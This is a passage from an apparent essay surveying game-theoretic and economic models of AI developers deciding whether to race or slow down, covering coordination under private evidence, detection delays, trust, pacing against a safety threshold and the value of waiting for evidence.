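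These steps resemble the chain of reasoning in the two-developer game, except that each takes a period of real time. Developers that know θ is 0.7 also know that nobody had a reason to slow in period one, so the steps never begin.

The table shows the share of developers slowing when θ is 0.7.

| Error in each signal (standard deviation) | Period 1 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 15 | Most are slowing from |
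|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 67% | 74% | 78% | period 2 |
| 0.1 | under 1% | 45% | over 99% | over 99% | period 6 |
| 0.05 | under 1% | under 1% | 19% | over 99% | period 12 |
| 0.01 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | about period 144 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |

In this example, better private evidence makes the slowdown later and more abrupt. With an error of 0.01, the share of developers who slow down stays under 1 percent for about 140 periods, and then almost all of them switch within about seven. By the time the cutoff reaches 0.7, developers' estimates are so close together that it passes nearly all of them at once. With an error of 1, the estimates are spread out, so the cutoff passes them a few at a time.

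Koh and colleagues point out that a sudden shift of this kind needs no outside event. The developers continue doing what they did before, without the new public information or change in shared expectations that observers often use to explain such shifts. Someone watching during the lull would see no sign that a slowdown was approaching.

### Why the square of time is the dividing line

Rearranging the cutoff equation gives the distance the cutoff moves in each period:

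μₜ₋₁ − μₜ = √(1/βₜ₋₁ + 1/βₜ) × Φ⁻¹(μₜ).

The cutoff moves in smaller steps as the developers' evidence becomes more precise. If each period brings one more independent signal of the same quality, precision grows in proportion to time and the errors shrink like 1/√t. The sum of these errors, 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.5 + …, grows without limit, so the cutoff keeps moving until Φ⁻¹(μₜ) reaches zero, which happens at 0.5. If precision grows faster than the square of time, the errors shrink faster than 1/t, so their sum is finite and the cutoff can stop short of 0.5.

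The main theorem is that if precision grows more slowly than the square of time, everyone takes the risk-dominant action in the long run, wherever they started. If precision grows faster, they end up with the other action for a range of θ. The theorem assumes a starting share strictly between 0 and 1 and doesn't cover growth at almost exactly the square of time. The result for slow learning also holds when everyone starts out racing, because the first step already brings the cutoff below 1.

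Developers learn quickly when they pool evidence in repeated meetings. If each developer meets a random other in every period and they exchange everything they know, the precision of their information doubles each time. When the first signal has an error of 0.05, the cutoff settles at about 0.775, so at θ = 0.7 no developer ever slows. Almost all of them would be slowing by period 15 if they learned independently. Pooling does not prevent a slowdown if the first signal has an error of 0.1, because the cutoff then settles at about 0.67.

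Fast learning can also preserve a slowdown. Suppose θ is 0.4, so that racing is risk-dominant, and 75 percent of developers slow at the start. The cutoff begins at 0.25 and rises towards 0.5. If developers with an error of 0.05 learn independently, the cutoff passes 0.4 after about 12 periods and they go back to racing. If they pool their evidence, the cutoff settles at about 0.35 and they keep slowing. In this model, shared evidence makes developers more likely to continue as they started, whether they were racing or slowing.

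Information that arrives early moves the final cutoff further from 0.5 than the same information arriving late, because early choices affect all later ones. But a temporary burst of fast learning does not change the long-run result. If laboratories pool their evidence for a year and then learn slowly and separately, they still end up taking the risk-dominant action, though perhaps much later.

### Laboratories that share evidence

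Five developers can double their evidence for only a few meetings before each has everything the other four have. After that, their precision grows only as fast as new results come in. Learning is then slow, but this does not restore the favorable result, because the evidence is no longer private. If all five see exactly the same results, each can work out that nobody slowed last period. They then slow only if their common estimate of θ reaches 1, which is very unlikely when θ is 0.7 and they have good evidence.

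The starting point therefore matters under full sharing too, though for a different reason than in the theorem. How much it matters for real laboratories depends on how much evidence each keeps private. If some evidence stays private, a developer can still suspect that a rival has seen something alarming and slowed down.

Visible participation has a similar effect in the model. Koh and colleagues show that a noisy private signal of how many others slowed works like extra evidence about θ, because it multiplies precision in every period. Even if the multiplier is only slightly above one, precision eventually outgrows the square of time. But their signal lets developers distinguish very small shares, such as one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. If five companies are all racing, the number that slowed is zero, and they learn little about θ from it.

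The model also leaves out leadership, because each player looks only at its own payoff in the current period. Koh and colleagues prove that the cutoffs are the same for any number of players. Suppose five developers know that θ is 0.7, and each counts the share slowing among the other four. If two of them slow for one period, the other three each see a share of one half and follow, because slowing gives them 1.2 instead of 1. The first two lose 0.3 each in the first period and 0.05 each in the second. From the third period on, all five get 1.7 instead of 1. A pact between two companies to stay slowed for two periods would therefore end a race that would continue even with better evidence. One company acting alone would not be enough, since the others would get only 0.95 from slowing.

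Whether learning is fast or slow depends on how quickly developers respond to one another. The dividing line between the two stays at the square of time, however short the delay in responding. But if developers learn at the same speed per month and respond more often, each period brings less new evidence and the cutoff moves in larger steps. In the example with an error of 0.05, responding ten times as often would bring the shift forward from the twelfth of the original periods to before the end of the first. With no delay, developers use the cutoff of 0.5 at once. Seeing and answering one another's choices more quickly therefore helps here, while sharper private evidence does not.

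### Changing conditions and slow adjustment

Koh and colleagues keep θ fixed. Some older models let conditions change and have a single outcome even when everyone is perfectly informed. *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) describes an economy in which people choose between two sectors, each of which is more productive when more people work in it. Without shocks to the sectors' relative productivity, the model has many equilibria. When relative productivity changes at random and can reach values where one sector is better whatever others do, the economy can follow only one path for any given path of productivity.

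Suppose a developer can change course only occasionally, for instance between training runs. Everyone is racing, and conditions are just short of the point where slowing is best regardless of what others do. Conditions may well cross that point before the developer can next change course, and the others would then begin to slow. This makes slowing worthwhile slightly before the point. Other developers can work this out, so slowing becomes worthwhile slightly earlier still. The same argument applies to racing, starting from conditions where racing is best regardless of what others do.

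In *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001), players see the current payoffs and how many others are taking each action, but can switch actions only at random times. As the wait between these times approaches zero, each player ignores what the others are doing and switches to the risk-dominant action at the first opportunity. With θ at 0.7, fully informed developers that are all racing would then slow, whereas in Koh and colleagues' model they race forever. *Shocks and Business Cycles*, by Frankel and Burdzy, extends the single-outcome result to shocks that tend to reverse themselves and to cases where players' own choices affect how often they can switch.

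Koh and colleagues describe their model as loosely the opposite of these models. Their players can switch freely but respond to the past, while a player who is locked in has to predict the future. AI developers probably both respond to the past and predict the future. A company that signs a multi-year contract for computing power has to predict what its rivals will do over those years, but its board may base that prediction mainly on what the rivals did last year.

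The case for a single outcome is weaker if commitments last a long time. Burdzy and colleagues find that the starting point can matter again when the delays between chances to switch are not negligible. For AI developers, these delays may be long compared with the time it takes for conditions to change. A data center takes years to pay for itself, while the evidence on acceleration can change within months.

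The direction of change matters too. Shocks in these models can move conditions either way, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the benefit of slowing may mostly rise. Suppose θ starts at 0.7 and rises by 0.02 a month, and developers respond only to what others have already done. If they always know θ exactly, they race for 15 months, until it reaches 1, and then all slow at once. For most of that time they would have been better off slowing together, but more evidence about θ would not have made them slow sooner.

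## Two rivals deciding when to stop and whether to stay slow

In Fudenberg and Koh's two 2026 models of AI firms, both firms know how dangerous the next step is, so the models are not global games. A firm may not know whether its rival has stopped or would ever stop. Stopping is permanent in *Racing to Ruin*, but firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time, so the problem is also whether they stay slow.

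### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While at least one firm is advancing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever occurs at hazard rate λ, which never falls as the leading technology improves. The risk comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

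Consider a firm whose rival has just stopped. One more month of scaling would raise all its future profits by, say, 4 percent, but might also destroy them. The firm should continue while the monthly chance of disaster is below 4 percent and stop once it is above. If π(tᵢ, tⱼ) is a firm's profit when its own technology is at level tᵢ and its rival's is at tⱼ, the date on which two level firms reach this point satisfies

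∂ log π(tᵢ, tⱼ) / ∂tᵢ = λ(t) at tᵢ = tⱼ = t.

The left side is the proportional gain from scaling and the right side is the hazard. Suppose the gain stays at 50 percent a year, while the hazard starts at 10 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year, all as continuous rates. The hazard equals the gain after about four years.

If both firms can see a stop the moment it happens, neither runs past this date. A firm whose rival has already stopped will stop by this date, because the hazard of running alone now outweighs the gain. Now suppose both firms are still running on that date. If A stops, B sees it and stops too, because B is now running alone. A can therefore end the danger by stopping. If A continues, it can do no better than it would against a rival that had stopped, and even that is worse than stopping. The same reasoning applies to B, so the race ends by that date in every equilibrium.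 As in Gale's chain of responses, one player's visible move leads the other to follow, and the argument extends to more than two firms.

The firms stop too late to be safe. In the example, the chance of a disaster within the four years is 63 percent. Each firm also ignores the harm that its progress does to its rival's profits. If that harm is 25 percent a year, each firm's profits rise by only 25 percent a year when both scale. Under the binding agreement that is best for both, they would then stop after 2.3 years, and the chance of disaster would be 31 percent. Neither calculation counts losses to anyone outside the two firms.

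Stronger competition makes firms stop later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm gets a share of a prize that grows by 30 percent a year with its own technology, and the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year. If the firms always share equally, both stop after one year. If a one-year lead brings 73 percent of the prize instead of half, the last firm stops after 1.9 to 3.5 years. A monopolist would stop at 1.9 years. The firms may stop at different times within this range, but they cannot stop together before 3.5 years, because each would gain by continuing a little longer than the other.

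These results depend on the danger ending when research ends. If the hazard instead stays at the level it has reached, stopping only prevents it from rising further. A firm then stops when the gain from scaling falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising and r is the firm's discount rate. In the four-year example, this expression never reaches 0.4, while the gain is 0.5, so neither firm ever stops. A severe but steady danger gives firms no reason to stop, because stopping would not reduce it. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the main risk comes from training the next AI model or from using current ones.

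### When a stop takes time to notice

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the disaster can still happen. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium.

In the main numerical example, read in yearly rates, scaling raises a firm's own profits by 50 percent and lowers its rival's by 25 percent. The discount rate is 10 percent, and the hazard is 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing. The firms would do best to stop immediately, but endless racing is also an equilibrium if they take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. The limit is that long because the hazard is so high. With a hazard just above the 50 percent gain from scaling, it falls to five years, which is still probably much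 longer than an AI company would need.

A more realistic problem with delay is that the firms stop too late. Each wants the other to stop first, because the second to stop keeps any lead it gains before noticing that the first has stopped. Fast detection makes this lead small, while every extra week of racing still puts both firms at risk, so neither firm benefits from holding out for long. With instant detection, the race would end by the date when the hazard reaches the gain from scaling. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough detection, the average overshoot past that date is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay. In the example, their formula gives a limit of about five months if firms notice a stop after a week on average, and about two weeks if they notice after a day. These limits apply to every equilibrium, so the actual overshoot may be much smaller.

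### When the rival might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would respond at all. In a variation on the same example, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is either rational or never stops, and that only the firm itself knows which. They call the second type irrational, but a rational company that had privately concluded that the danger was slight would behave the same way. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

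Two rational firms can stop in two ways. One firm can go first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. Or both can stop on a date they both expect, without waiting for confirmation. If the average delay is two years, stopping together requires trust of at least 9 percent and going first requires at least 17 percent. This produces three zones:

- Below 9 percent, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
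- Between 9 and 17 percent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they never stop.
- Above 17 percent, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever in any equilibrium if trust is high enough. At 50 percent trust, the chance is at most 4 percent.

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner, but it also makes an agreement to stop together less risky to break. A firm can keep racing past the agreed date, wait to see whether its rival stopped, and then stop as well. This means a long period of needless danger if detection is slow, but the firm loses little by checking if detection is fast. It therefore prefers to check, and when both firms do this, neither stops.

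The table shows how much trust each way of stopping requires in the example.

| Average delay in noticing | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to go first | Result if trust is 8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% | They may stop together or race forever |
| 18 months | 9.9% | 14% | They race forever |
| 3 months | 29% | 6.3% | One can stop first and the other follow |

At this level of trust, stopping together fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3 years, and going first becomes worthwhile only once it drops below about seven months. Better monitoring that brings the delay between these two points therefore leaves the firms with neither way to stop. Even shorter delays don't guarantee a stop. With a delay of three months, the theorem shows only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most 56 percent, and even with instant detection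 the upper limit is 30 percent.

Trust this low can be enough only because the example makes disaster so likely. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, and companies notice a stop after six months on average, a company needs trust of 19 percent instead of 8 percent to go first. But the conflict between the two ways of stopping doesn't depend on these numbers. AI companies that agree on a common date to stop may need a penalty for any company still running after that date. They need it more as monitoring improves, because a company then loses less by checking that the others have stopped before it stops too.

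### Changing speed at any time

Few proposals for an AI slowdown would have companies stop forever. If firms can restart, the result in *Racing to Ruin* that caps the race no longer holds, and each firm can threaten to resume if the other does.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which followed Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development, models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm races if it moves at speed 1, pauses if it stays at speed 0, and paces if it moves along the threshold at speed g. Existing technology above the threshold stays dangerous, so a pause does not end the risk until the threshold catches up.

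Suppose that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by a proportion α of 50 percent and lowers its rival's by a proportion β of 30 percent, that the discount rate is 30 percent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard is the same however far above the threshold the firms are. There are two cutoffs for this hazard:

- (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.10 in the example
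- (1 − g)α, which is 0.25

Racing adds half a year of progress per year compared with pacing. If both firms race, this adds 10 percent a year to each firm's profits. If the hazard is below 0.10, this gain is worth the risk even to firms that could bind each other to pace, and no equilibrium has them pacing forever. A firm that slows alone gives up 25 percent a year because its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above 0.25, a leader on the threshold would rather slow for a while even against a rival that always races, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.10 and 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms prefer to pace.

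If the hazard instead rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold as harmful as it is under the rising hazard.

An example from the intermediate range shows why a firm willing to slow may still refuse to go first. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The leader is exactly on the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If it races immediately, it gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit rate. If it paces until its rival catches up and both then race, it gets 0.3396, because a short period of safety doesn't make up for its lost lead. But if the rival also paces after catching up, the leader gets about 0.370. Slowing therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 percent if its rival doesn't respond in kind and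 raises it by 7 percent if it does. The leader should slow if it thinks there is at least about a 17 percent chance that its rival will respond in kind.

In the equilibrium with pacing, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader lets it. If the lagging firm slowed earlier, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to accommodate it. Outsiders who saw the lagging firm racing while the leader held back could therefore wrongly conclude that the slowdown had failed.

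Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In the example with a constant hazard, the cutoffs would fall to 0.06 and 0.15 if safety advanced at 70 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent. A hazard of 0.20 would then be high enough for a leader to slow without any promise from its rival.

### The point past which pausing no longer pays

Firms that are level with each other but already above the safety threshold would have to pause until safety catches up, giving up growth while still exposed to disaster. If the wait is too long, they prefer to keep racing, although both would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

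In the example, with a hazard of 0.20, waiting for safety to catch up stops being worthwhile when the firms are about 0.8 years of full-speed work above the threshold. From there, safety would need 1.6 years to catch up, with a 28 percent chance of a disaster during that time, so the benefit is too distant and too uncertain. Firms that race from the threshold reach this point in 1.6 years, when the response window closes.

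The table also shows how long a firm can hide its progress before pacing breaks down. In this version of the model, a firm's new capabilities are hidden from its rival and don't affect profits or risk until the firm deploys them. Each firm paces until it sees its rival do anything else, then races forever.

| Hazard per year | Outcomes from the safety threshold | Longest pause that level firms accept | Longest deployment lag that sustains pacing |
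|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Racing only | None | None |
| 0.12 | Racing or pacing | 5 months | 8 months |
| 0.15 | Racing or pacing | 12 months | 22 months |
| 0.20 | Racing or pacing | 19 months | 55 months |
| 0.50 | Pacing only | 33 months | Any length |

A firm that secretly races during a lag of one year gains a lead of half a year's full-speed work before its rival can react. It keeps this lead even if the rival then races forever. A longer lag makes cheating more profitable, and the threat of a race no longer deters it once the lag exceeds the limit in the last column. Lags of several months between internal and public models matter most when the danger is only slightly above the lower cutoff. At a hazard of 0.11, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is four months or less.

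Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from the evaluation group METR, could shorten or remove the lag. This would make pacing possible in more cases, but joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection does no harm here, because both firms are known to be rational and neither needs to check whether the other is capable of restraint.

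### Private doubts about a working slowdown

In both models, the firms always agree about how dangerous the race is. *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010) studies players whose assessments of their situation differ slightly. Its model is a true global game, though it isn't about AI. Two partners decide in each period whether to stay in an arrangement, which ends for good when either leaves. Conditions change at random between periods, and each partner observes them with a small private error.

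In a slowdown, staying means continuing to hold back and leaving means returning to the race. A developer that stays while the other leaves suffers a loss because its rival gets a head start. If both developers knew the conditions exactly, the size of this loss would not affect the best equilibrium, because each would know when the other would leave and neither would be left behind.

Small private errors change this. As in the one-period game with two developers, a developer at the switching point thinks there is about an even chance that its rival will leave. The loss therefore strongly affects its decision, even though developers with precise signals almost always leave at the same time and rarely suffer it.

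*Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (2007), the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the paper, includes an example in which leaving immediately is worth 5. With common knowledge, equilibria range in value from 5.3 to 9.9. With tiny private errors in each partner's information, only one equilibrium remains, worth 7.4. This value falls as the loss from being left behind grows, and if the loss is large enough, both partners leave almost immediately.

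Private errors can still leave more than one possible outcome. When conditions in the same example vary less from period to period, there are two stable equilibria, worth 5.2 and 9.5. A slowdown could then succeed almost as well as under common knowledge or fail almost at once, depending on what the partners expected of each other.

If conditions hardly vary at all, Chassang shows that cooperation survives private doubts only if

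value of continued cooperation > gain from breaking away + loss from being left behind.

With common knowledge, the last term drops out. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 more per quarter to each developer than racing, breaking away gains a developer an extra 1 in that quarter, and a payoff next quarter counts 90 percent as much as one now. Future restraint is then worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. With common knowledge, the slowdown can last no matter how much a developer would lose by being left behind, but with private doubts it can last only if that loss is below 8. If the loss is 10 and doubts are private, both developers go back to racing immediately, although each would have preferred to continue the slowdown.

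An agreement can therefore fail without any cheating or bad news. It also follows that developers could make a slowdown last longer by reducing the loss from being left behind. For example, they could require a company to announce a return to full speed a month in advance, provided that the others could verify that it waited.

A company's finances matter for the same reason. In the thesis, richer partners find cooperation harder under common knowledge, because the extra income from the joint project means less to them. When partners have private doubts and the loss from being left behind is large enough, poorer partners find it harder instead, under standard assumptions about attitudes to risk, because that loss hurts them more. A developer close to running out of money might be the first to leave a slowdown, even if it believed in the slowdown's purpose.

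### A race with a final winner

Pacing in the intermediate range depends on each firm's threat to race if the other does. A common objection to a pause is that this threat is empty if the first company to build superintelligence wins for good, because the loser could never carry it out.

Part of this objection is sound. Arguments for lasting cooperation often rely on folk theorems, which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a good outcome in an endlessly repeated game. *Catastrophe and Cooperation* (Heijnen and Dam, 2018) studies climate agreements in a game where a catastrophe can cause an irreversible change of state, and finds that no folk theorem guarantees the best outcome, however patient the countries are. A prize for arriving first can also be enough to drive a race that harms its participants. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn,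 2026) models companies racing to be first to artificial general intelligence. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

Cooperation is still possible without a guarantee. Suppose two equal companies are competing for a final prize, and a disaster before then would destroy it for both. If both stay slow, the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and the delay makes the prize worth 10 percent less to them. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 0.9 × ½, or about 40 percent of the prize's original value.

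If one company breaks away and the other notices in time to race on equal terms, each has a 50 percent chance of winning if no disaster happens. Breaking away is then not worthwhile if a race carries more than a 19 percent chance of disaster. If the other notices late enough to leave the first with a 70 percent chance of winning, the chance of disaster must be above 42 percent to deter the first from breaking away. If the other notices only when the race is over, the chance must be above about 60 percent. The threat of a race is therefore weaker when the race has a final winner, but it takes a secret head start that the other company cannot make up to defeat it.

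In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, cooperation unravels backwards from the end. Nobody cooperates in the last round, so nobody has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. The objection sometimes relies on this argument, which fails in a coordination game because mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round. If the danger is above the upper cutoff in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing requires no threats.

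*Racing to Ruin* doesn't rely on threats either, but a final prize could undermine its argument in another way. The model assumes that the gain from scaling, minus the hazard, keeps falling as a firm advances. Near the end of the race, the gain from one more step could be enormous, and a firm that would have stopped a year earlier might continue. A final winner also makes cooperation harder to sustain in Chassang's model. If the race has a 20 percent chance of ending each quarter despite the slowdown, the value of future restraint in the example falls from 9 to about 2.6, and the largest loss that cooperation can survive falls from 8 to 1.6.

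The effect of a prize for arriving first depends on the size of the prize, and Gan estimates this effect in a calibrated model with three laboratories. When full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. This is an upper estimate because Gan removes the contest before removing the other cause of racing, that each laboratory bears only part of the risk it creates. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

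In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish every capability finding slow to the coordinated pace without any threat of future racing, because none of them can get ahead. Real laboratories publish late and keep some of their research private, and immediate publication would also give their findings to foreign rivals outside any agreement. But the result suggests that reducing what a laboratory can win by being first could be an alternative to making threats of future racing credible.

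## When waiting for better evidence makes slowing too late

Firms that have gone too far above the safety threshold keep racing because a pause would take too long to benefit them. A developer can also miss its chance to slow down well before that point, while it is still deciding. Collecting better evidence makes a needless slowdown less likely, but it takes time, and the response window may close first.

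### One developer with a monthly indicator

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI progress has become self-accelerating. Each month it checks an indicator, such as the share of research tasks that its AI agents finish without help. The indicator reads high with probability 0.7 if progress is self-accelerating and 0.4 if it is not. Each month there is also a 10 percent chance that the response window closes.

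The calculation is simplest in odds. A belief of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. A high reading multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and a low reading multiplies them by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If progress really is self-accelerating, the logarithm of the odds rises each month by an average of

0.7 × ln 1.75 + 0.3 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.184.

For a belief to rise from 20 to 50 percent, its log odds have to increase by ln 4, or about 1.39, which takes about 7.5 months of average evidence. Reaching 80 percent takes twice as long, about 15 months. The chance that the window is still open is about 45 percent after 7.5 months and 20 percent after 15.

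Real readings would not follow the average. If progress is self-accelerating, there is a 34 percent chance that the first three readings are all high, which is enough to raise the developer's belief above 50 percent, and a 24 percent chance that its belief has not reached 50 percent after ten months. Over all possible sequences of readings, there is a 50 percent chance that its belief reaches 50 percent before the window closes, and a 28 percent chance that it reaches 80 percent. Both figures are higher than those for average evidence because some sequences begin with a run of high readings.

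How sure the developer should be before slowing depends on how much it would lose by being wrong. Suppose slowing cannot be reversed and always involves a loss of 0.5. It brings a gain of 1 if progress is self-accelerating and the window is open, and no gain otherwise. If the developer had only one chance to decide, it should slow if it believes the probability that both conditions hold is above 50 percent. The table shows what happens if it can wait and slows as soon as its belief reaches a chosen level.

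| Belief at which it slows | Slows in time if progress is self-accelerating | Slows needlessly if it is not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.010 |
| 72% | 32% | 2% | 0.023 |
| 80% | 28% | 1.5% | 0.022 |

The developer gets the highest payoff by slowing once its belief reaches about 72 percent. Because the evidence is so weak, the developer still misses the window in two thirds of the cases where slowing would have helped, even at this threshold. If the window had a 30 percent chance of closing each month, the best threshold would fall to about 60 percent. If the window never closed, the developer would lose nothing by waiting and would slow only when nearly certain.

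A better indicator helps much more than a more patient developer. If the indicator read high with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 instead of 0.7 and 0.4, average evidence would reach 50 percent in 2.6 months, when there is a 76 percent chance that the window is still open.

The example also assumes that the window closes at the same rate whether or not progress is self-accelerating. In practice, it probably closes faster if progress is self-accelerating, which is the only case where slowing is worth anything. A developer that estimates its deadline by averaging the two cases will think it has more time than it does.

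### Convincing a second developer

Suppose the slowdown needs two developers, each with its own indicator, and their readings are independent once we know whether progress is self-accelerating. Average evidence would convince both at the same time, but actual readings vary, so one developer usually takes longer and the slowdown has to wait for it. The table also allows three months to carry out the slowdown, because the developers may have to finish training runs, renegotiate contracts for computing power and settle terms. It shows the chance of completing each step before the window closes if progress is self-accelerating, counting a developer as convinced from the moment its belief first reaches the required level.

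| | Required belief of 50% | Required belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One developer is convinced | 50% | 28% |
| Both are convinced | 38% | 18% |
| Both are convinced and have carried out the slowdown | 28% | 13% |

These figures assume that each developer knows immediately when the other is convinced. If each waits to see the other slow first, or if they begin looking for acceleration at different times, they need more time. Each extra month reduces the chance of success by a tenth of its current value, so a six-month delay cuts it almost in half.

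Developers can do some of the work before they are convinced. If drafting terms and arranging inspections early cut the time needed to carry out the slowdown from three months to one, the chance of success at a required belief of 50 percent would rise from 28 to 34 percent. These preparations don't commit anyone to slowing down, so they require much less evidence than the slowdown itself.

### Two irreversibilities

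The developer in the example waits past 50 percent because it cannot take back a decision to slow. Economists call the value of keeping such a decision open "quasi-option value." The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The idea began in environmental economics as an argument for caution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that society should be slower to develop wild land when the land's future value in its natural state is uncertain, because it can develop the land later but cannot restore it afterward. Henry (1974) called this the irreversibility effect.

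Racing past a dangerous level of capability may be irreversible in the same way. Suppose going past it earns a developer 0.15 in each of two half-years but has a 20 percent chance of causing permanent damage equal to a loss of 1. Even if it holds back, the developer will know after the first half-year whether going ahead would cause the damage. Going ahead immediately has an expected value of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Waiting half a year and then going ahead only if it is safe has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The developer should therefore wait, even though going ahead immediately is also profitable on average.

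Slowing can be irreversible too. A developer that slows may permanently lose its lead, its best researchers or its largest customers, and it cannot recover money it has spent on data centers. The same reasoning favors racing until the evidence is better. The economist Charles Sims notes that in environmental policy, sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweigh the effect of irreversible environmental damage, which leads to less protection overall. Sims reconsiders this result for cases where the damage comes from crossing an avoidable tipping point, which is closer to the concern about AI.

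Either kind of irreversibility can outweigh the other. If a developer can regain its position after a pause but nobody can withdraw a dangerous capability, the developer should slow early, on modest evidence. It should wait for stronger evidence if pausing would permanently lose its lead but safety researchers could catch up later. Many developers probably face both problems, which makes reversible slowdowns especially valuable.

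Even a reversible pause has limited value. In the example with the monthly indicator, suppose the developer could pause for one month, keep the window open during that month and then return to its old position. At a belief of 20 percent, this pause would be worth a sacrifice of at most 0.003, compared with 0.5 for the full slowdown. At 50 percent, it would be worth about 0.012. Early warning signs therefore justify small sacrifices, such as postponing one training run, well before they justify large ones.

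### Whether waiting produces the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for holding back a technology while evidence comes in. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster will eventually happen, in which case it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it does, each industry using the new technology has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times the industry's output.

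As long as no disaster happens, society becomes more confident that none will. The 20 percent chance of disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is therefore to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later, beginning with the industries where it could do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60.

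When the damage from a new technology would be larger than its output, the technology should spread more slowly the faster it improves, for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement makes being stuck with it more harmful. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay loses relatively little. When the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. In either case, private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage.

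This supports slowing AI early, but the model describes how widely industries use a technology, not how fast companies develop it. It also leaves out rivals who might go ahead anyway, and it assumes that society learns about the danger over time, regardless of how much it uses the technology.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes the last assumption. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible uses for which society has adopted AI. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harm would cause a loss of 4, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If society can learn from use and reverse course, immediate full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39 percent,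 because full adoption for one period reveals whether AI is safe. If society can't reverse course, it should be more careful. For example, with a 20 percent chance of harm, it should start at about 69 percent of full adoption and expand if no harm appears.

Whether AI developers can keep gathering evidence of acceleration during a slowdown depends on where that evidence comes from. If it comes from studying existing systems, they lose little information by slowing. If it comes only from building the next system, a complete halt also stops them from learning, and a slowdown that still allows small, closely watched experiments may be better.

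### The case for a short pause late in development

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse aging. Suppose people now have an average of 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97 percent.

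Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, r is the rate at which safety research lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

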